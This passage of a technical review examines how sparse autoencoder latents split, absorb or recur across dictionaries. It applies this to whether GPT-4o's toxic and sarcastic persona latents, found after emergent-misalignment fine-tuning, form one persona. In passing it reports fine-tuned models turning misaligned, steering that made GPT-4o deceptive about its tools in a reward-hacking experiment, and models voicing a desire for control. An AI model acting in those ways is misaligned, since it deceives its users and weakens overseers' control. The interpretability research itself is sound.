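Trained SAEs don't necessarily reach the optimum that these theories describe, so a theorem about that optimum may not predict how they behave. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 small SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features. About eight features were active at once, which made the setting harder than many toy experiments. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a pair in the way theory predicts. Nearly all the latents pointed somewhere between the true features, even though the reconstructions were almost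 perfect. Splits, which here meant two latents that nearly duplicated the same feature, appeared only with the larger of two dictionary sizes, in 5 of 20 runs.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) counted the active latents in language model transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The count grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size between 4,000 and 32,000 latents. A method that splits the model's weights into components used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, regardless of how many were available. This suggests that many of the extra latents are subdivisions, although several real features could also share one weight component.

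Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case that splitting reflects real finer structure, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that larger dictionaries should then recover more of them, starting with the most common. Broad latents that disappear at one size should return at a larger one, once the dictionary has room for both the broad feature and its subtypes.

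The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. On three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), the two largest SAE sizes recovered every level best, though some broad features disappeared and returned as the SAEs grew.

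Dorrell's theory rules out a parent and child that are active together, whereas Peng and colleagues expect them in large dictionaries. This is probably because the two theories treat sparsity differently. Dorrell's objective penalizes all activation, so moving part of the parent into the child always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit how many latents can be active on each input and add no further penalty. If the limit is high enough, the parent and child can both be active without worsening the objective. If it is too low, combining them improves the objective again, and Peng and colleagues' theory requires a suitable level of sparsity. Their results make it less likely that splitting is inevitable, but still need to be repeated on the token-by-token activations of a chat model.

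In a toy experiment, the strength of the penalty decided whether growth stopped. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three small logic problems, so that the number of meaningful features was limited, and then trained SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. They counted effective features as

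$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is latent *i*'s share of all activation, so that rarely active latents count for little. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as dictionaries grew. With 0.01, it kept growing at every size they tested. With 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

Dorrell's theory offers an explanation for why a stronger penalty stops the growth, even though the penalty also favours narrow latents. A new latent can lower the loss only if the reconstruction error on some data point is longer than λ. Under a weak penalty, another latent can lower the loss even when errors are small, so the dictionary keeps subdividing. A stronger penalty stops growth sooner, but it also pushes the remaining latents harder to absorb each other's cases.

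### Features that form continuous families

Some features, called feature manifolds, have no inherent number of parts. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found examples in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, which represent the days of the week and the months of the year each as points around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions and a latent has only one direction, so an SAE has to cover the circle with several latents, each active on one arc.

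Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on artificial data arranged in a circle. The loss kept falling as they added latents that each covered a shorter arc, and the circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss stopped improving. Each arc is a real part of the circle, but the number of arcs depends more on the dictionary than on the model.

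They then worked out when this would starve other features of latents. Suppose that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when *n* latents cover it. If β is less than α, covering common manifolds more finely beats finding rare features, and the number of features that an SAE with *N* latents discovers grows only as

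$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many latents would find only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α and β for a real model. When the points on their artificial manifolds also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped subdividing early. But evidence from Llama 3.1 8B suggests that real SAEs do subdivide manifolds. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues needed far more latents to capture a manifold than it has dimensions, across five types of SAE. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for decades and others for the final digit.

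Even the circles can be interpreted in more than one way, because another study produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated features, one per month. If the months are twelve separate features, a dictionary that gives them twelve latents would be correct and would not be splitting a single feature.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to keep broad latents in a large dictionary. They arrange the latents in a fixed order and require several opening stretches of the list to reconstruct the activation on their own. Leaving out a term that prevents inactive latents, the loss is

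$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. Their main SAE for Gemma 2 2B used *m* = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose that the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "Lily" comes much later. If the later latent absorbed this case and the broad one didn't fire on "Lily", fewer latents would be active, but the reconstruction from the first 2,048 would get worse because it can't use the later latent. Latents within the same stretch can still absorb each other's cases, so the protection is only partial.

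In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still fired on both names. On the spelling task in Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed one latent per first letter, while the standard SAE needed three. It was also better at isolating single concepts, and most of its scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

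The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues found its latents about as easy to interpret as the standard SAE's, but *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) found Matryoshka latents harder to interpret than ordinary TopK latents. That study used an earlier layer and a tenth as much training data, which may explain the difference. In its Matryoshka SAE, labels predicted activations better for the innermost latents (an average correlation of 0.74) than for the outermost (0.57), so broad latents may be easier to label.

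These results show that a large dictionary can keep its broad latents, but those latents may not match units in the model. As Shi and colleagues note, the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so a Matryoshka SAE could learn a tidy latent for female words even if the model never uses those words as a group.

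## When two latents count as the same feature

Latents are numbered in unrelated orders in separately trained SAEs, so latent #10 in one has no special connection with latent #10 in another. To claim that a latent has split, researchers need a rule for finding its counterparts in the larger SAE. Comparing labels isn't enough, because two latents labelled "sarcasm" may activate on entirely different texts.

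### Three measures of similarity

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines three measures, each of which is 1 for a perfect match. Decoder similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions, so it compares what the latents add to the reconstruction. Activation similarity compares when the latents are active, and how strongly:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\text{mean}(f_j f_k)}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(f_j^2)\;\text{mean}(f_k^2)}}$$

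Here $f_j$ is the activation of latent *j* on a token, and the means run over all tokens in some body of text. Two latents that are never active on the same token score 0.

Causal similarity compares effects on the model's output. Let *F*(*x*) be the output, such as the next-token scores, that the rest of the model computes from the activation *x*. Removing latent *j*'s contribution changes the output by

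$$e_j = F(x - f_j d_j) - F(x)$$

and causal similarity is the formula for ρ with these changes in place of the activations.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. Suppose a model represents sarcasm by a single direction, and four tokens have 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of it. A dictionary could split sarcasm into a latent for mild sarcasm, with activations 1, 2, 0 and 0, and a latent for strong sarcasm, with activations 0, 0, 3 and 4. Both latents add the same direction, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose that pirates and ships always appear together in some text, and that the model represents them by perpendicular directions with equal strength. A latent for each would have activation similarity 1 and decoder similarity 0. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so we can't use reconstruction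 error to choose between the two measures.

Causal similarity alone can't determine whether two latents count as the same feature. It is 0 for the two sarcasm latents because removing an inactive latent changes nothing, but steering with either would have the same effect because steering adds only the decoder direction, which they share. Small differences in direction can also have large effects. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if later layers ignore the first coordinate, they have opposite effects on the output.

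On real activations, decoder similarity and activation similarity sometimes agree well. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that, where decoder similarity was above 0.5, it accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* found less agreement between the measures across five tiny SAEs for a children's-story model, which differed only in their random seed. About 1% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, while about 30% had one with an activation similarity that high.

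Part of that gap probably comes from how often the latents are active. Each of these SAEs activates 16 of its 64 latents per token. Two unrelated latents that are each active on a quarter of tokens, always at the same strength, would have an activation similarity of 0.25 by chance. The SAE for GPT-4o activates only a tiny share of its latents on any token, so the chance level for a typical latent is close to zero, and the same score is stronger evidence that two latents represent the same feature.

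### Matching by optimal transport

A common way to match two dictionaries is to pair their latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. This can't represent a split, because it matches the parent to only one child. In their stitching experiments, Leask and colleagues instead linked every pair of latents whose similarity was above a cut-off, and swapped each linked group as a whole. This allows a parent to have several children, but two latents are either linked or not, so the links don't measure how much of the parent each child has taken over.

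Optimal transport can match one latent to several. A latent's energy is its mean squared activation, scaled so that each dictionary's total is 1. Each latent in the first dictionary is like a pile of sand, and each latent in the second is like a hole, with sizes equal to their energies. The sand must fill the holes exactly. Moving a unit of sand from latent *j* to latent *k* takes $2(1-\rho_{jk})$ units of work, so moving sand between latents that are active together takes little work. The plan that takes the least total work shows what fraction of each latent goes to each counterpart.

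Suppose that a parent latent in a small dictionary gives way to three children in a larger one. Each child copies the parent's activation on its own share of the text and is inactive elsewhere. If a child holds a share *s* of the parent's energy, the mean of the product $f_{parent} f_{child}$ is *s* times the parent's energy, and the formula for ρ reduces to √*s*:

| Child | Share of the parent's energy | Activation similarity to the parent | Cost per unit moved |
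|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.45 | 1.11 |

If these are the only latents involved, the plan has to send 50%, 30% and 20% of the parent to the three children, which is correct. A one-to-one match would pair the parent with child 1, miss the other half of the parent's energy, and make children 2 and 3 look like new latents. A cut-off of 0.7 on activation similarity would give the same wrong result, since a child needs at least 49% of the parent's energy to pass. At most two children of any parent could pass, and a parent that split into three equal parts would seem to have vanished because none of them would.

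Decoder similarity would find all three children in this idealised case because they share the parent's direction. A real child's direction usually also has a component specific to that child. If that component is perpendicular to the parent's direction and as large as the shared component, the cosine similarity between child and parent falls to 0.71, barely above the cut-off that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2.

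Absorption, by contrast, can leave both similarity scores high. If a specific latent has absorbed 20% of a general latent's energy, the activation similarity between the general latent and its surviving counterpart is √0.8, or about 0.89, and their decoder similarity can still be 1. The surviving latent is nevertheless inactive on a fifth of the original's energy, which the transport plan assigns to the specific latent.

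In a full dictionary, all the latents compete for the same counterparts, so the plan matches them less cleanly. The method also adds a term that spreads each latent's energy over more counterparts, which makes the plan stable and quick to compute but can create apparent splits. When the researchers compared SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open model, with themselves, only 28 to 29% of the energy stayed on its original latent. In GPT-2, 77 to 81% did at the same setting. Anyone using the method to look for splits should therefore run this self-comparison first.

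The plan can resemble a split even when the two dictionaries are the same size. In two of the children's-story SAEs, which differ only in their random seed, a latent for words like "mom" and "dad" sent 98.75% of its energy to a similar latent in the other dictionary, but this made up only 55% of the receiving latent's energy. The first latent therefore looks like a part of the second.

### How much random seeds matter

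Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 33,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, which sets the initial weights. They then matched latents one to one between SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match. By this test, 42% of latents were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the figure was 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in just one.

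If a latent from a small Pythia dictionary has no match in a larger one, that is poor evidence that it split, because more than half of latents have no match even in a second dictionary of the same size.

Other measurements are more favourable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, latents reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About half reappeared in nearly every run, and 8 to 10% in almost none. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs. Many of those pairs could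 still be poor matches, because the figure is an average similarity rather than the share of latents that matched.

One-to-one matching doesn't explain why Paulo and Belrose's figures are lower, because using nearest neighbours instead barely changed their results or those of Gerasimov and colleagues. The studies used different models, layers and SAEs, and the type of SAE matters. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, only 0.3% of latents almost never reappeared in a ReLU SAE with the λ penalty, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with about as many active latents. The ReLU SAE reconstructed activations less well, however. The type of SAE may also explain why Leask and colleagues, who used a sparsity penalty too, found so little disagreement between SAEs of equal size.

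Dictionary size has no consistent effect on overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share that almost never reappeared rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline for the same model, layer and dictionary sizes in which they claim to see a split.

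Latents that don't reappear aren't necessarily noise, since some have good labels. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its label predicted its activation with 91% accuracy. The closest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 with it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. But a good label doesn't prove that a latent is a real feature, because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also get high label scores, although few of their latents reappear.

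A feature can persist across training runs even when its latent doesn't, partly because an SAE may have more latents than there are features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The latents matched the true features well (0.95) but matched each other less well across seeds (0.77). With the extra latents, each run can learn a different set of good approximations to the same features.

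Several features may also lie in a small shared subspace, which different SAEs split into different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered much the same plane, but those 20 features reappeared across SAEs only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. In GPT-2, the latents that rarely reappeared also spanned similar subspaces across seeds. If a persona latent has no match in another dictionary, it is therefore worth checking whether a group of latents there spans its direction.

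Persona latents may be more stable than average. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents but only 11% of those for stable ones. Labels for stable latents more often described phrases and broad groups of meanings, which are closer to what a latent for a character represents. However, the models were small, and the experiment didn't examine personas separately.

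Agreement between seeds also has to be compared with a random baseline, because the nearest neighbour in a large dictionary will be somewhat similar by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each score with the score of random dictionaries. In SAEs trained with little compute, decoder similarity could be within 1.5% of this baseline even when the reconstruction error seemed to have levelled off.

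### Comparing latents in different models

If different models share features, discoveries about one model may carry over to others, as Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. But decoder directions from different models don't share a coordinate system. A direction in GPT-2 has 768 entries and one in Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, so their cosine isn't even defined. Even when two directions have the same number of entries, their cosine tells us little. A model could rotate all its activations, and adjust the weights that write and read them to compensate, without changing its output, so entry 5 in one model needn't correspond to entry 5 in the other.

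*Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher on the forum LessWrong, compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. It applied one copy's SAE to the others' activations and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The scores were negative from the second block of layers onwards. Applying the best-fitting rotation to the activations raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99 across the model.

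The post also reports cosines above 0.9 between the copies' decoder directions without any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with this. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation should leave the best matches at around 0.2. The reconstruction test is more convincing because it uses the activations. An SAE for one layer of one copy also failed to transfer between an early and a late stage of the same training run, so decoder directions may not be comparable even within one model after long training. A brief fine-tuning run should change them much less.

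Researchers can use activation similarity to compare latents from different models. They run both models on the same text and compare when the latents are active, aligning the tokens if the models split text differently. This can show that two latents respond to the same villains, but not that they affect the models' behavior in the same way.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared effects on behaviour by training a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They steered one model with a direction and the other with the translated direction, and a judge model rated the similarity of the answers from 1 to 5. A low rating could mean that the second model lacks the feature or that the map translated it badly.

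A crosscoder learns the correspondence during training. It has one set of latents for both models, and each latent has a single activation but two decoder directions, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$, one for each model. The relative size of these directions shows which model uses the latent:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^A\|}{\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the latent, and a value near 1 means only model A does. Training favours shared latents because they can lower the error on both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some latents for each model alone. On artificial data, this recovered more of the features that only one model had, but it usually also produced more false alarms. To check the shared latents, they used them to translate a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, where it had a similar effect.

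In principle, a crosscoder could show that one model has a single feature where another has three. The crosscoder would need three latents to reconstruct the second model, and their directions in the first model would be nearly parallel. But crosscoders also have a dictionary size, and their latents can split for the same reasons as an SAE's. A crosscoder's design also affects how narrow its latents are. For the same pair of models, the standard crosscoder had one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, while the version with reserved latents had several narrower ones for pro-China narratives.

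### When a persona latent has split

The clearest test would use SAEs of several sizes, each trained with several seeds on the same layer of the same model. A persona latent would count as split if it met these conditions:

1. The broad latent reappears in most of the small dictionaries. If it depends on the seed, its absence from a large dictionary needs no further explanation.
2. Most of the large dictionaries have no single latent that takes over most of its energy. Where one does, this is absorption at most.
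3. In each large dictionary, a few latents together receive nearly all of the parent's energy, and most of their own energy comes from the parent. A latent that draws heavily on other parents is more likely to be a combination. The text should include plenty of the character in question, because the shares depend on it. In the children's-story SAEs, 91 of 120 shares differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families.
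4. Steering with each child produces recognisably the same character as steering with the parent. Otherwise the parent may have been a mixture of characters.
5. The children differ in something other than strength or wording, and the same division recurs across seeds. A villain in fiction and a villain in jailbreaks would be a meaningful division of a villain latent. Mild and strong villainy along one direction would still be two latents, but hardly two personas.

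## Whether GPT-4o's toxic and sarcastic latents are fragments of one persona

Wang and colleagues used only one SAE for GPT-4o, so their results can't show whether a smaller dictionary would have one broader latent in place of the persona latents. But they did compare the ten latents with one another. Fragments of one persona should have similar decoder directions and similar effects on behaviour, and the same fine-tuning should strengthen them.

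### Four kinds of sarcasm

Wang and colleagues checked whether some of the ten latents represent the same concept by computing the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. The latents are significantly more similar to each other than random latents are, but they are not equivalent. The most similar are #89 (sarcastic advice), #31 (sarcasm/satire), #55 (sarcasm in fiction) and #340 ("what not to do"), which all relate to some kind of sarcasm. The toxic persona latent, #10, is not in this group.

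In web text, #89, #31 and #55 differ mainly in where the sarcasm occurs. #89 is most active in long passages of mock advice, such as yoga instructions that have the reader fall on their neck. #31 is most active when a writer reports somebody else's sarcasm, and #55 when a fictional character is sarcastic. The boundaries are less clear in chats. In one of the top examples for #89, a user asks for the opposite of good advice about passwords, and the assistant describes a bad password. The assistant isn't mocking anyone, and the text would fit #340, the latent for the opposite of common sense, at least as well.

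Random latents are a weak baseline for judging how similar the ten latents are to each other. Wang and colleagues chose these ten because each raises the same misalignment score, so their directions probably share a component even if the latents belong to unrelated characters. The extra similarity among the four sarcasm latents is more informative because the other six were chosen the same way.

### Three readings of the cluster

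GPT-4o may have one malicious, mocking character, which the dictionary splits by setting into latents for fiction, advice and so on. Or it may have several distinct characters, such as a villain and a mocker, that fine-tuning strengthens together. Or the latents may represent combinations of parts rather than whole characters, with parts such as sarcasm, contempt and fiction also occurring in other combinations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) takes a mixed view, describing a dominant toxic direction in GPT-4o and, separately, several directions that together define a sarcastic persona.

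| Reading | Decoder directions | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persona, split by setting | Share one large component | Same character in different settings | Strengthens the latents together |
| Distinct characters | Little in common | Different kinds of misbehaviour | Different data strengthen different latents |
| Combinations of parts | Similar wherever a part recurs | Partly overlapping misbehaviour | Strengthens latents whose parts suit the data |

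Similarity alone can't decide between these. Suppose that the fragments of a split persona share a direction of length 1, and that each adds a direction of length *a* for its own setting, perpendicular to everything else. The cosine between any two fragments is then

$$\cos = \frac{1}{1 + a^2}$$

This is 0.8 for *a* = 0.5, 0.5 for *a* = 1 and 0.2 for *a* = 2, so a real split could leave fragments that look only loosely related.

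If #55 were an even mixture of sarcasm and fiction, it should be about as similar to other fiction latents as to other sarcasm latents. The top ten include two latents with fiction in their labels, #274 and #401, but neither is among the four most similar to #55. Sarcasm therefore seems to make up more of #55's direction than fiction does. If the labels of #274 and #401 are right, this slightly favours a sarcastic persona split by setting over an even combination of parts.

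### Effects on behaviour

Steering with the toxic latent has different effects from steering with the sarcastic ones. The toxic latent, #10, increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while #31, a sarcastic latent, does increase factual errors. If both represented one character who was criminal and careless with the truth, steering with either should produce both effects. In the reward-hacking experiment, Wang and colleagues also found a latent for characters who lie to each other. Steering with it made GPT-4o more deceptive about its tools, but steering with #10 did not.

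The differences among the sarcasm latents are harder to interpret. Latent #55 has the strongest effect on satirical and absurd answers, while #31 causes errors, but the setting could explain this, since a model pushed towards satirical news will invent facts whoever the narrator is. To separate the effects of character and setting, one could average the four decoder directions and steer with the average, then with what remains of each direction after subtracting it. If the latents are fragments of one persona, the average should produce the mocking character, and the remainders should change only the setting. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

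Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice, which is often cartoonish, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, tend to activate latents #31 and #55. Models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice, which contains more technical detail, tend to activate #249, a latent for understatement. The pattern for models fine-tuned on insecure code differs most from the others.

Wang and colleagues measured all these activations on the same evaluation prompts, so differences in the prompts can't explain them. The prompts are questions to an assistant, so if the latents were fragments divided strictly by setting, we would expect #89 to rise but not the latents for fiction and reported speech. The activations count against a split by setting, but only weakly, because in chats all three latents are most active on requests for a sarcastic assistant. The settings in their labels may matter only in web text.

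The same data also count against a single persona that is both toxic and sarcastic. Models trained on subtly wrong advice are slightly more misaligned than those trained on obviously wrong advice, although latent #55 is less active in them. Part of this difference may come from the grader, which excludes satirical answers. But if the latents were fragments of one persona, they should have risen together when Wang and colleagues increased the share of bad data in a training set. Instead, #10 rose while some of the other top latents did not.

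The models' behaviour differs in similar ways. Those trained on insecure code are less misaligned in every category and especially less prone to factual errors, but more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy. This is roughly what one would expect from #10 without the satire. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommend fewer illegal actions than those trained on obviously wrong advice.

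Toxic and sarcastic latents often become more active in the same models, as they did in the four open models Vetter and colleagues studied. Latents for role-play also became more active in those models, while those for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active. The increases in toxic and sarcastic latents plausibly have a shared cause, but that cause needn't be a single persona. Training on bad advice could make a model more likely to adopt either a villainous or a mocking character, because both would give such advice.

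On this evidence, #10 is probably not a fragment of the same persona as the sarcasm latents. It is less clear whether the four sarcasm latents are fragments of one persona. Their directions suggest that they share something, but it could be a tone that many characters use.

### One misalignment direction or several

Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that trait directions from models trained on different data were similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, as expected if narrow fine-tuning always strengthened the same persona. Removing such a direction from several misaligned models made them more aligned. The same method also produced directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so a general direction can coexist with narrower ones.

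Li and colleagues found that much of this agreement depends on the format of the training data. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. When they rewrote the medical advice as code, its direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. The direction from the tastes rewritten as code had a cosine of −0.12 with the medical direction. Training on odd tastes can also cause misalignment, so the 0.80 may reflect a persona that both datasets strengthen. But then the same content should strengthen the same persona when written as code, unless the format affects which persona the model adopts.

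Ordinary cosines can also overstate agreement, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and unrelated trait directions may all have large components along the high-variance ones. Drake and Eberstadt therefore whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. For example, if activations vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, whitening turns the nearly parallel directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

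After whitening, the directions from four kinds of bad data had little in common. The cosine was 0.27 for insecure code and medical advice, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs. Whitening lowered the cosine for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Directions from separate training runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another, so chance differences between runs don't explain the low values. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice also did not remove its misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a "structured subspace", in which each dataset strengthens a largely separate direction.

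Nadaf found much more agreement in Qwen2.5-14B. For each of four domains, he extracted four directions that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one. He measured how much these sets overlapped across domains, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular sets to 1 for sets that span the same space. The average was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Models fine-tuned on different domains also shared a direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 against a baseline of 0.11.

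The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf contrasted reckless with careful in every domain, so some agreement between domains was likely from the start, and he measured it without whitening. His method also couldn't have found a second character, such as a mocking one, because no prompt described one. Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned with aligned answers, which can differ in many ways besides the speaker's character.

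As a control, Nadaf extracted directions for style, such as formal or casual wording, the same way he extracted those for persona. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace. If Qwen represents character and style mostly separately, it would be unsurprising for GPT-4o to represent a villain and a sarcastic tone separately too. But sarcasm conveys more attitude than formality does, so it may be closer to character.

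Different fine-tunes may also use the same parts of the network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, which move information between tokens, in three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Three of the top five locations were the same in every version, and activations at these locations in one version could partly replace those in another. This is consistent with a single persona, but if personas largely share their circuitry, as Beckmann and Butlin suggest, separate villain and mocker personas would also use many of the same heads.

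### Breaking "evil" into parts

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared trait directions with individual latents. They extracted directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from Llama-3.1-8B and computed each one's cosine with the decoder directions of all 131,072 latents in a crosscoder. The highest cosines were 0.35 for evil, 0.38 for sycophancy and 0.26 for hallucination. These are the six latents closest to evil:

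| What the latent responds to | Cosine with "evil" |
|---|---|
| Torture, sexual violence and sadism | 0.354 |
| Manipulation, exploitation and creating division | 0.305 |
| Prompts that try to get around safety measures | 0.268 |
| Theatrical, philosophical monologues | 0.267 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 0.264 |
| Boundaries between speakers in role-play | 0.257 |

These matches are well above chance, since the best match among that many random directions would be about 0.07. But the closest latent accounts for only 13% of the trait direction, measured by squared cosine. The ten closest would together account for 73% if they were all perpendicular to each other, but only 21% if every pair had a cosine of 0.3.

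Jiralerspong and Bricken interpret this as evidence that personas are made up of several features. The latent for theatrical monologues is also among the ten closest to hallucination, and they suggest that it might be a general role-playing feature. When they used the crosscoder to translate the evil direction into Qwen3-8B, Qwen became manipulative and predatory, whereas Llama had become dark and nihilistic. The translation may have weighted the parts differently, or Qwen may express the same direction differently.

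A latent for sarcastic or ironic language is the second closest to sycophancy, and one for satirical news is among the ten closest to hallucination, but neither is among the ten closest to evil. The link between satirical news and hallucination fits GPT-4o's behaviour well, since #31 causes factual errors. These results, from a different model, also give some support for treating toxicity and satire as separate.

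Llama may still have a single direction for evil despite the low cosines. Steering with the trait direction makes the model's answers malicious, so the direction may be a single unit that the crosscoder split among several latents. The direction may also include differences in format or topic between the evil and harmless answers, which would lower its cosine with even a perfect "evil" latent.

Decomposing trait directions with SAEs also faces more general objections. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) ran a direction for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from Gemma 2 2B through an SAE's encoder, then did the same with a vector of zeros. The results were almost identical. The most active latent activated at 95.0 for corrigibility and 89.1 for the zeros, and the next at 36.3 and 35.9.

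A trait direction is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the encoder's learned offsets dominate the result. Scaling up the direction doesn't fix this, because the offsets cancel large components that ordinary activations have whatever the text is. The trait direction lacks those components because it is computed by subtracting one average from another, which removes them. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoided this problem by comparing decoder directions instead of running the trait directions through the encoder.

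Mayne and colleagues' other objection does apply to them, because a trait direction also contains whatever the model does less of when it shows the trait. Among latents that were active on either corrigible or non-corrigible prompts, 51% were more active on the non-corrigible ones. An encoder can't output negative numbers, and a list of the highest cosines also leaves out the negative ones. Part of the "evil" direction could be the absence of the helpful assistant, which can't be seen in such a list.

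Negative components can produce false matches. In Gemma, one latent was strongly active on non-corrigible prompts but not on corrigible ones, so the corrigibility direction pointed away from it. A second latent was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but the corrigibility direction pointed towards it because it had a cosine of −0.82 with the first. Some of the apparent parts of evil could be false matches like this.

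Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two sets of activations separately, then subtracting. Wang and colleagues' model diffing already does this with the original and fine-tuned models, so neither objection undermines their ten latents. OpenAI's later study covers decreases by examining latents whose activation fell, including the assistant latent.

### Facets of evil during pre-training

The composition of a trait direction can also change during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted an evil direction from successive checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The earliest direction it could extract, after about 0.22% of pre-training, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one, but could already steer the finished chat model.

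They also sorted the evil answers used for extraction into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose pride is threatened, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Threatened pride and idealism were rare throughout, while sadism increased early on, when the direction was changing most. Sadism also increased during the training of Apertus-8B, a second open model.

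"Evil" thus seems to cover a mixture whose proportions can change while the direction remains useful. But the categories describe answers, not directions, and the extraction prompts influenced which categories appeared. Showing that sadism and instrumental harm are separate parts would require extracting a direction for each and comparing the two.

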